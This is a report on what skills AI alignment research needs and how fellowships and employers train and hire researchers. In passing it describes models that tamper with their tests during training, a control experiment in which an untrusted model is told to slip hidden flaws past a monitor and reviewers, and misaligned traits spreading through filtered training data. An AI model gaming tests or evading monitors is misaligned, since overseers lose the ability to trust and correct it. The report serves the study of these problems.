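# Which skills AI alignment research needs, and how to train people for them

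## Alignment research and the kinds of skill it uses

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers, or humanity more broadly, intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Most of this research happens in AI companies, non-profit organisations, universities and a few government institutes. It draws on programming, statistics, mathematics and philosophy, and people in the field disagree about which it needs most.

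The difficulty starts with how developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They feed a model enormous amounts of text and adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules themselves. A model could have learned any of many different goals and still score well. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats this as the core of the problem, because nobody can deduce a model's motives from its behaviour.

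A typical alignment task starts with a model that, while being trained to write code, learns to pass its tests by tampering with them. Researchers worry that a model that learns one mild form of misbehaviour will develop worse ones. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of the field, lists a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers explicitly ask for the mild misbehaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that cheats. They then remove the request and measure whether the model behaves better than one trained without the request.

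Foundational work covers conceptual, philosophical and mathematical research on what alignment requires, and is not tied to any one current model. Its best-known branch, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of goals, decisions and reasoning in idealised agents. One of its problems, called tiling, concerns an AI that can rewrite itself or design its successor. The problem is to find the conditions under which the successor, and each one after it, keeps the original's goals. A researcher defines a formal agent, states the conditions, and looks for a proof or a counterexample.

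Some foundational questions cannot be settled by proof or experiment. Work on them is conceptual research in the strict sense, because it can be checked only by argument. One such question is what it would mean to align an AI with people whose own preferences are muddled. A reply posted under Ngo's essay calls alignment a "two-body problem" because it needs a theory of the humans as much as a theory of the AI.

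Control research looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, by limiting what they can do and watching what they do. Suppose a company wants to have software written by a powerful model that it doesn't trust. A control researcher has a weaker, trusted model score how suspicious each piece of code is, and human reviewers read the most suspicious pieces. A colleague then plays the adversary and instructs the powerful model to slip a hidden flaw past the trusted model and the reviewers. The two researchers measure how often the flaw gets through and how much useful software the company still receives.

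Strictly speaking, control is not alignment research, because it does nothing to give the model the right goals. But many organisations do both, and surveys group both under "technical AI safety", which Arb Research defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

It is harder to say where alignment research ends and other AI research begins. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they liked) made language models more obedient. It also made them better at finishing tasks, which a company would want even if it had no interest in safety. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, has defended the development of the method, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's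 founders, regards much existing research as useless or harmful.

Ngo therefore stops sorting research by its effects and proposes two other criteria. The first is whether the work focuses on a model's worst behaviour, including rare behaviour that appears when the model expects no one to notice, or on its average performance. The second is whether the work tries to understand the cognition inside the system or only its outward behaviour. By these criteria, Ngo places agent foundations furthest from ordinary AI development, because it focuses on the worst case and studies cognition. Control focuses equally on the worst case but studies behaviour.

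### From idealised agents to language models

The field began with theory partly because there was little else to study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, studied how a machine much smarter than people would reason and choose. No such machine existed, so its researchers worked with idealised ones. During the 2010s, companies and university groups brought in the methods of machine learning. Later, when language models could converse and write code, researchers could run experiments on them.

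The change was abrupt, as shown by the founding dates in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of the field. Only 13 of roughly 70 technical organisations date from before 2020. All ten groups classed as working on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations, date from 2021 or later, and the three specialists in evaluations (tests of what models can do and tend to do) all opened in 2023. MIRI itself had left technical research for advocacy by 2024. However, Ngo observes that language models confirmed one idea from the earlier period, that a single system would improve at many tasks together. People worried about alignment expected this when most machine-learning researchers still studied one task at a time.

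### How many people, and where they work

McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and the other 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy.

McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. Inside the large AI companies he tried to count only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, which gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers found these numbers low, and one put DeepMind's safety team alone above 40. McAleese concedes that the method misses staff who do safety work some of the time. It also misses nearly all independent researchers. But it overcounts in other places, since the technical total includes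 20 people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers whose staff mostly support other people's research.

Some of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from better counting, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one lacked. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went upwards, and inferred that the true present figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical people. McAleese replied that his newer model gives each organisation its current size for every year since its founding, which inflates the estimates for past years but not the present one. This weakens the reader's inference but doesn't refute it, because McAleese had also found organisations that he had earlier missed.

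There does not yet seem to be a comparable headcount for 2026. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff, and Arb Research also puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent. One more year at that pace would bring the technical total to about 730.

Adding up the active organisations in McAleese's list by category gives the following spread.

| Category | What the work involves | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
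|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | Mostly experiments across several topics, such as oversight and resistance to attack | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | Reading a model's internal computations | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | Testing what models can do and tend to do | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | Studying and improving the behaviour of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | Making systems that learn from reward behave as intended | 29 | 5% |
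| AI security | Defending AI systems against attack and misuse | 21 | 3% |
| Control | Using untrusted models safely | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematics of idealised agents | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | Other theory, forecasting, systems of many AIs and more | 41 | 7% |

The small numbers near the bottom can mislead because McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category. McAleese counts all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for control, alignment evaluations and the model's character. McAleese also puts the UK's AI Security Institute entirely under evaluations, although it does control research too. The count of 11 control researchers is therefore too low. Arb Research, which sorts by research agenda instead of employer, estimates 5 to 50.

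Arb Research's review gives no figure for agent foundations. It lists between 1 and 10 people for most of the neighbouring theoretical agendas, but these ranges don't add up to a total because one person can appear under several agendas. The whole field probably has about a few dozen theorists. Arb Research says the review mostly captures work on which someone could already write a paper, so it tends to miss early and half-formed conceptual work.

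Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by the companies that sell them. That is close to McAleese's total for all technical people. The field has 600 technical people or about twice that, depending largely on whether those company teams are counted. Even the higher figure is a small part of the AI industry, and Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of five leading AI companies.

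### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Knowing someone's research area tells you little about their daily work. Two people in interpretability may have less in common with each other than either has with somebody in control, so MATS sorts people by working style. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders. They described three archetypes.

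A Connector originates research agendas by joining theory to experiment. yams and colleagues give as examples Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation, Redwood Research, specialises in control. A Connector might spend Monday reading two essays that disagree about whether a model could hide its goals throughout training, and Tuesday writing a memo on what each view predicts. On Wednesday a colleague shows her that her favourite prediction follows from both views, so it can't decide between them. By Friday she may have a better prediction and a small experiment to test it, or she may have nothing, and the following week is much the same. Connectors usually need a long time to produce anything useful, because they first have to absorb several rival views of the problem. yams and colleagues add that Connectors are prone to anchoring on their own theories, so regular argument with other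 people is very important for them.

An Iterator runs experiments quickly and well within an existing agenda. The central example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. An Iterator might start Monday by checking six training runs from the weekend. Two crashed because of a bug, which they fix before lunch. The other four suggest that an effect shrinks as models get larger, so they drop one explanation, launch a dozen runs to distinguish between the two that remain, and have charts for the team by Thursday. On Friday they queue enough runs to keep every processor busy until Monday. Good Iterators always know how they would use spare computing power. With enough practice, many also develop research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without guidance, though some never lead a team of their own.

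An Amplifier has enough technical background to be useful as a researcher but mainly manages, communicates and organises, which makes other people more productive. In one week, an Amplifier might learn from separate conversations with five researchers that two of them are building the same dataset, and persuade one to stop. The Amplifier might also rewrite the opening of a paper that nobody outside the team could follow and settle a dispute over computing time, though none of this work would appear under the Amplifier's name in a publication.

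The archetypes are a rough vocabulary drawn from interviews, and nobody has measured how well they fit real people. Experienced researchers are often impossible to classify, as yams and colleagues acknowledge. A mathematician who only proves theorems about idealised agents also fits all three archetypes awkwardly, because most Connectors can design and run experiments. Perhaps yams and colleagues left out such researchers because they recommend their scheme especially for thinking about current jobs and funding.

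### Two meanings of "conceptual"

People in the field often divide its work, and its applicants, into conceptual and technical. This conflates the skill a person uses with how the result can be checked. The skill might be drawing distinctions, proving theorems, writing software or designing experiments, and the result might be checked by experiment, by proof, or by argument alone.

In control research, the skill needed to come up with an idea can be very different from the skill needed to test it. Researchers start with a conceptual step: they assume that the model is already working against its developers and ask what the developers could still safely get out of it. Shlegeris is on the list of Connectors, not Iterators. Yet the resulting protocols can be tested by experiment, with a colleague attacking them and counting how many attacks succeed.

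Tests for deception, by contrast, can take a lot of engineering to build, yet interpreting their results can depend on a conceptual argument. A test may need a simulated workplace, working software tools and thousands of runs. The logs record exactly what the model wrote, but more runs of the same test won't settle whether it was strategic deception, a reflex, or a model playing the part of a liar. Arb Research lists published critiques that make this complaint, and some of the critics accuse the whole line of work of reading human traits into models.

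Agent foundations is mixed in another way, since it needs both proof and argument. Other mathematicians can check the proof of a tiling theorem, but the proof can't show that the theorem's idealised agent resembles any AI that a company will build. Showing that takes argument or, eventually, experiment. The published classifications are inconsistent here. Ngo files agent foundations under the science of cognition, beside interpretability. Arb Research's adaptation of his scheme also has a class for mathematics and philosophy, which supplies concepts to the others. It places formal predictions of power-seeking in that class and tiling under cognition, although both consist largely of proving things about idealised agents.

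Newcomers find out sooner that an idea was wrong when the question is easier to check. A training programme can't make a question easier to check, though it can teach people to write better software or argue more carefully.

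## How people are trained and hired

Most people enter alignment research through short programmes run by non-profits and AI companies. They usually take an online course first, then do an engineering bootcamp, a part-time project with a mentor, and a fellowship, which is a mentored research placement of about three months. After the fellowship, they look for a job.

### From a first course to a first job

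Joanna would probably begin with BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches online. BlueDot says each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. Most people start with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialise, which for Joanna would mean technical safety. BlueDot counts more than 10,000 alumni and advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programmes, Thomas-Walters (2026) objects that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. She also reports that BlueDot has raised $35 million. Even if it had spent all of that on courses, the cost would be at most about $3,500 per alumnus.

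The bootcamp, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), is much harder to get into. It teaches programmers in London to run machine-learning experiments. Joanna would take a coding test and then an interview. The staff would look for skill in Python and signs that she means to work on safety rather than on AI in general. The course lasts five weeks. After an optional week on neural networks, participants work in pairs, spending a week on each of interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and finish with a small project. On one day, they build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.

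ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places on the course that began in January 2026. The May course drew 571 applications, and ARENA made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers), so it accepted 5 or 6 per cent of applicants. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. The number of software engineers fell from seven in January to one in May. Two courses are too few to show a trend, but Joanna would be competing with people who are already partly in the field.

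ARENA pays for participants' food, lodging and travel. The best indication of its total cost is a grant of £817,200 from Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, recorded in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). It's unclear how many courses the grant paid for, but if it covered three courses of 28 people, it would come to nearly £10,000 per person.

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote, so Joanna could keep her job. She would apply to a project that a mentor proposed, and if the mentor chose her, she would spend about three months on it, usually with a few other people. This might be her first piece of research.

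A fellowship is full-time and pays a stipend. For autumn 2026, MATS offers a ten-week fellowship with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, and it covers housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing alone come to about $30,000 per fellow. Each fellow works on a research project under a mentor, and a research manager helps plan the work and sort out problems between fellow and mentor.

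Fellowships at AI companies pay more. Anthropic's lasts four months and provides $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month of computing, or more than $125,000 per fellow in total (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). In one project Anthropic describes, fellows had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even when the fellows filtered the data rigorously. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a fellowship called Astra, where some fellows stay for six months.

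Even if nobody turned Joanna down, all this would take about a year. ARENA opened applications for its May course on 24 February, and the course ended on 26 June. MATS's autumn deadline was 7 June, while the ARENA course was still running, and its autumn fellows finish on 4 December. If Joanna took the BlueDot course in January, she would be looking for a job the following winter, or later if she also did a SPAR project.

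Few people take every step, though. In a rough count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, only 12 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand. Among the 218 MATS alumni in that count, 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Most fellows seem to come from a degree, a job or independent study.

Where fellows go next depends partly on who runs the fellowship. Anthropic reports that more than 40 per cent of its first cohort joined the company full time. MATS has no such jobs to offer, so its fellows apply elsewhere. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 54 per cent of those who replied had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer.

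Those alumni were looking for work when there were far fewer fellows. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek, who reviewed what organisations have published about hiring, that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If the 1,100 full-time workers in McAleese's headcount increase by a fifth each year, the field adds about 220 posts a year, or 440 if he missed half the people in it. There would then be between five and eleven graduating fellows for every new post. The comparison is crude because some people do two fellowships, some return to a degree, some replace someone who has left, and some work independently. But most of the 2026 fellows can't be heading for new jobs in the field as McAleese counted it.

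### How programmes choose

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, puts the usual range at 1 to 5 per cent and its own rate at about 3 per cent. MATS accepted 33 per cent in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to figures in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

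Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the fullest account of how a fellowship chooses people. It covers the summer 2026 round, which began with 2,203 applicants. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors gave 519 of them a trial task or an interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

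Applicants could choose more than one track, so a person who chose both theory and experimental research counts in both rows below, whichever kind of project they were offered.

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental research | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8 |
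| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2 |

For the experimental track, MATS combined the scores as follows:

Total = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skill = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore counts for 7 per cent of the total score and machine-learning engineering for 17.5 per cent. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.60 if the applicant's experience was far from their chosen projects. A historian of science with a research score of 8 out of 10 would have it cut to 4.8, lowering their total by 1.6 points out of 10. This may be sensible for a ten-week experimental project, since there's little time to catch up. But it also means someone who could become a good experimental researcher in two years has a poor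 chance of getting in now.

Selection also seems to be quite a weak guide to how well people will do. MATS (2026) compared applicants' scores on its coding test with the ratings mentors later gave those who got in. In three cohorts, high scorers were more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted the scores had almost no correlation with the ratings. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Coding skill may still matter, though. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and if most of them did well on the test, their scores may be too similar to show how skill relates to the ratings.

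The rest of the application is somewhat more predictive, accounting for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The ratings are also flawed, because a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. The analysis deserves less trust than a published evaluation, since it appears to be partly machine-written and is not on MATS's own website. Still, other evidence also suggests that success is hard to predict. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reviewed his first impressions of 60 junior researchers and found that he had rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

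Forms and tests may be worst at finding people suited to foundational work. yams and colleagues thought a strong Iterator was fairly easy to spot from a CV or a fast coding test, but most of their interviewees thought that reliably identifying a Connector required several experts to talk with the person over weeks. One interviewee suggested that MATS interview everyone who passed a first screen. In the table of offers by track, theorists didn't do much worse than experimenters, but we can't tell from the table whether MATS picked the right theorists.

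### What the outcome figures leave out

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 have gone on to work on AI safety. This figure doesn't show how many of them would be doing so if MATS had never existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 fellows go on to work in the field, and so do 60 of 100 equally able people who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship has then added 20 people, not 80. If nearly 80 of those who missed a place had entered the field, the fellowship would have added almost nobody, but the 80 per cent figure would be the same.

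There are good reasons to think the gap is large. According to yams and colleagues, MATS finds it more reliable to choose people who are already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch, because the skills take years to develop and the research phase lasts ten weeks. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the report's most important finding, because people who would do the work unpaid are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

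Another, simpler weakness of the survey is that only 46 per cent of alumni replied. Of those, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, more than a third of them independently rather than for an employer. If no non-respondents were doing alignment research, the share among all alumni would be 36 per cent. That is surely too low, but alumni whose careers have gone well were probably more willing to reply, which would make 78 per cent too high.

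Even if Joanna would never have found a job in the field without a fellowship, someone else might have been hired in her place. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have got there and the employer wouldn't otherwise have found someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes she audited has published anything on the second condition. That condition matters because fellowships help people partly by giving them an advantage over other applicants. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill makes Joanna a better researcher wherever she works. A stronger CV helps her get hired over other applicants and saves the employer some effort, but it may do little for alignment research.

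None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. The best evidence comes from asking participants, and it suggests that the programmes have a real effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figures.

BlueDot Impact's evaluation of its 2022 alignment course is the most useful because it starts from a baseline. Of the people who took the course, 18 were already working on AI safety when it began, and 123, or 37 per cent of the cohort, were doing so about two years later. *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 20 (about 6 per cent of the cohort) of the additional 105 would not be in the field without the course. The estimate is based on graduates' replies in 2024 and the career plans they had given in 2022. At AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a project with a mentor, a similar share of participants, 5 to 10 per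 cent, plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

ARENA has less evidence about careers, because it surveys participants on the last day of the course. Six of the 26 participants in the May 2026 course had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had accepted them before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and ARENA credits two of those applications to the course, though neither of those two applicants had a job yet. There is better evidence that ARENA speeds up learning. Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn alone what the course taught in four weeks, not counting the final project. They thought the week on reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone, but the week on evaluations only 1.3. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material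 at all, which estimates in weeks don't measure.

When MATS asked about publications in its 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS didn't report the two answers separately, so many may have said only "possibly". Another problem is that the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The strongest claim comes from Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he's right, that one organisation may matter more than dozens of placements.

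Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main purpose is to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable aim, particularly if the research has only a few years in which to make a difference. MATS could measure its success by using a method Thomas-Walters proposes, which is to compare people who only just got in with those who only just missed, since much of the difference between them is due to chance. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would be an obvious group to start with. MATS could look up when each person first found a job in the field, without surveying anyone.

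Such a comparison would measure the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who replied to Thomas-Walters and has selected applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, guessed that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The comparison would leave those three out, because they were never borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters, answering a similar point from another reader, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, and a single cohort is probably too small to provide it.

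### Why supervision limits growth

BlueDot can teach thousands of people because they learn much of the material from a written curriculum. At ARENA, a few teaching assistants can support 26 participants. Fellowships are harder to expand because each fellow needs regular attention from an experienced researcher, and those researchers are busy with their own research. Kidd says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS mentors are unpaid and choose which fellows to take.

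Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 100 mentors and each trains three people over three years. If 10 per cent of those 300 trainees become mentors and no mentors leave, the field will then have 130 mentors. If 20 per cent do, it will have 160. If twice as many people apply, the mentors will turn more of them away but still train 300, so these totals won't change. After three such rounds, or nine years, the field would have about 220 mentors at the 10 per cent rate and 410 at the 20 per cent rate.

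More applicants could help indirectly if they let mentors choose better people, a larger share of whom later became mentors themselves. There is little sign of this at MATS, where mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, even as competition for places grew. Mentors may have come to expect more, or programmes may be unable to reliably tell very good applicants from good ones.

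Research managers can take over some of mentors' work. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, calls the supply of good mentorship a serious bottleneck. He reports that fellows estimate they get 18 per cent more done because of research management. By that estimate, a manager with six fellows would add slightly more than one fellow's worth of research. Filan says it is plausible but not obvious that the estimate can be taken at face value.

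The number of mentors at MATS has also grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and around 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in summer 2026, though some of them may supervise jointly. MATS is short of mentors it considers good enough rather than of volunteers, since it accepted only 27 per cent of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026. Employers report a similar shortage of senior researchers.

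## What employers say they cannot find

MATS has twice asked employers what kinds of people they lack. In early 2024, most wanted to hire Iterators so they could run more experiments. By late 2025, their greatest shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others, and many expected to want more Connectors soon. Some people who run training programmes now think the worst shortage is of managers and organisers, not researchers.

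### Demand in early 2024

yams and colleagues began by checking a claim that people in the field often made, that it mainly lacked research leaders. Their 31 interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. They promised everyone anonymity and published what they took to be the consensus, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held each view. They concluded that the claim was partly true. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations whose leaders were overstretched, and even these often needed someone good with people more than someone with new ideas.

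| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founders already supply the ideas and the management |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
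| Independent research, as funders saw it | Iterators | Connectors | Funders preferred work on a few existing agendas |

Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than AI companies or small organisations did, because they liked research that linked language models to older ideas about AI. Other organisations had little demand for Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. When yams asked one interviewee whether another "big ideas" person would help, the interviewee replied that "the ideas would have to be really good". Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS. yams and colleagues concluded that the field was probably attracting more inexperienced Connectors than it could employ, and that MATS should favour Iterators.

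According to yams, many interviewees asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. These numbers don't show how much employers valued each person. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the report because the team considered managers its most important hire. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators and is responsible for about half of what they produce. By that estimate, a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 Iterators if the organisation couldn't have hired them otherwise.

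Several growing organisations hoped to find an Amplifier who also had strong research vision, but found that people with vision were often bad at compromise. Their leaders already had vision, so they looked mainly for people who worked well with others.

### The shortage of supervisors

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last three months of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

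His main finding was that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise. Suppose a team has six juniors and two senior researchers, who can each supervise three people. A grant to hire ten more juniors would do little good, because the seniors would have to neglect the ones they already had. The team would do better to hire a third senior researcher, but other teams are looking for one too.

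Employers respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. A bad hire would use up time they can't spare, so they rely on trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate more than on interviews, qualifications or even publications. Hiring this way makes sense for each employer, but it leaves juniors fewer places to become senior. Some of the larger organisations had enough supervision to support more staff, but their own headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

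Research taste was the hardest skill to find or teach. Employers also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase and coordinate with other teams.

AI companies also needed people to build safety methods into products, which is a separate job from inventing those methods. These people might have to make a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The work takes years of software experience, and companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

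Employers still asked mainly for Iterators. But most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed thought AI would do more of the routine experimental work, so they expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Teichman later added that AI companies were starting to look for people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional taste.

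It's hard to know how much weight this forecast deserves. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. Interviewees in 2024 had differed in their predictions about future needs. An employer who expects to want Connectors in 2027 also has no reason to pay for training one now. But if Connectors take years to develop, someone will have to start training them before the jobs exist.

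Smaller organisations gave similar answers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They most lacked people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They were willing to hire people who had done excellent work in other fields, such as engineers from large technology companies. BlueDot recommends its own course as the way for such people to learn about AI risk, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

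### The case that generalists are scarcer

In April 2026, Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports university AI safety groups, argued that the field is constrained most by a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, founders and chiefs of staff (who help a leader run an organisation). They report that a research post often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may draw hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 from people who are competent, know enough about AI safety and are strongly committed to it.

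Kairos and Constellation base these figures on their own hiring, anecdotes from organisations they know, and about 30 conversations with senior leaders, not on a count of applications. They claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers and that the field can't make full use of its money and ideas without generalists. They don't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

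They blame the training system. They count about seven fellowships for non-research work, which will produce around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with at least 2,000 from research fellowships. But they also estimate that the field has a few hundred people doing non-research work and a few thousand researchers, so there is very roughly one new fellow a year for each existing worker in both groups. The imbalance in training may explain less than they suggest, unless the field now needs a larger proportion of generalists than it has.

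Kairos and Constellation's proposed remedy is the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 people, scheduled for June to August 2026. Each resident gets a budget and advice from experienced generalists to plan and run a project, such as organising a conference or building a recruitment system for several small organisations. Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have one within a year of finishing, so nobody can judge the programme by that standard before summer 2027.

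Kidd agrees that Amplifiers are scarce, and told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that they are the main hiring need at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. But he does not count ordinary operations staff among them, meaning people who handle things like contracts, offices and payroll. Kidd saw no lack of qualified applicants for operations jobs, and MATS had recently hired only 2 to 3 per cent of those who applied. The closest equivalent to an Amplifier in the technology industry is a technical programme manager, who coordinates engineers and understands their code without having to write much of it.

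Low status may put people off these jobs. Haimes said that people's faces fall when they hear that someone works in operations, and Kidd had heard the same from his own staff. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that the field gives too much prestige to researchers and prolific writers, and so loses people who might have started or managed organisations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he helped build such an organisation.

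The broadest recent survey of employers is *Survey results* (2025), for which the careers charity 80,000 Hours got responses from 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. They had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. None of these is a research profile, but the survey included policy work, so it can't be compared directly with MATS's mainly technical interviews. Several respondents also thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years' relevant experience, could be ready for a non-research job after a short course or fellowship, which is a much lower bar than Teichman found in technical research.

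Part of the disagreement disappears for research managers, who are generalists and also relieve the shortage of supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research management as a substantial bottleneck, because the job requires some knowledge of the research as well as management experience and strong interpersonal skills.

### How much independent evidence there is

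Żurek's April 2026 review of published evidence on hiring covers roughly the previous three years. She found plenty of junior researchers, too few senior ones to mentor them, and many operations posts that were hard to fill. She also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide decide which AI safety projects foundations should fund, and they don't have time to consider every promising one.

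Żurek found no solid evidence on whether the field has too few leaders or founders. A shortage of leaders could easily stay hidden. If an organisation can't find a suitable new director, a researcher may take the job out of a sense of duty, and the vacancy disappears. She also found almost no public information about what policy organisations need.

Żurek warns that a few people and organisations supply most of the published evidence, especially Kidd, MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kidd managed the first MATS study and guided the second, and 80,000 Hours based its 2026 article on a conversation with him. Żurek relied on MATS's studies for much of her review, and Kidd gave her feedback on it. She had entered the field a few months earlier through Constellation's Astra fellowship. The agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than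 it would be if each had interviewed different people.

Job advertisements provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) counts the main skills in AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. An advertisement could list more than one skill. The table gives the three most common skills for each type of employer.

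| Employer | Advertisements | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

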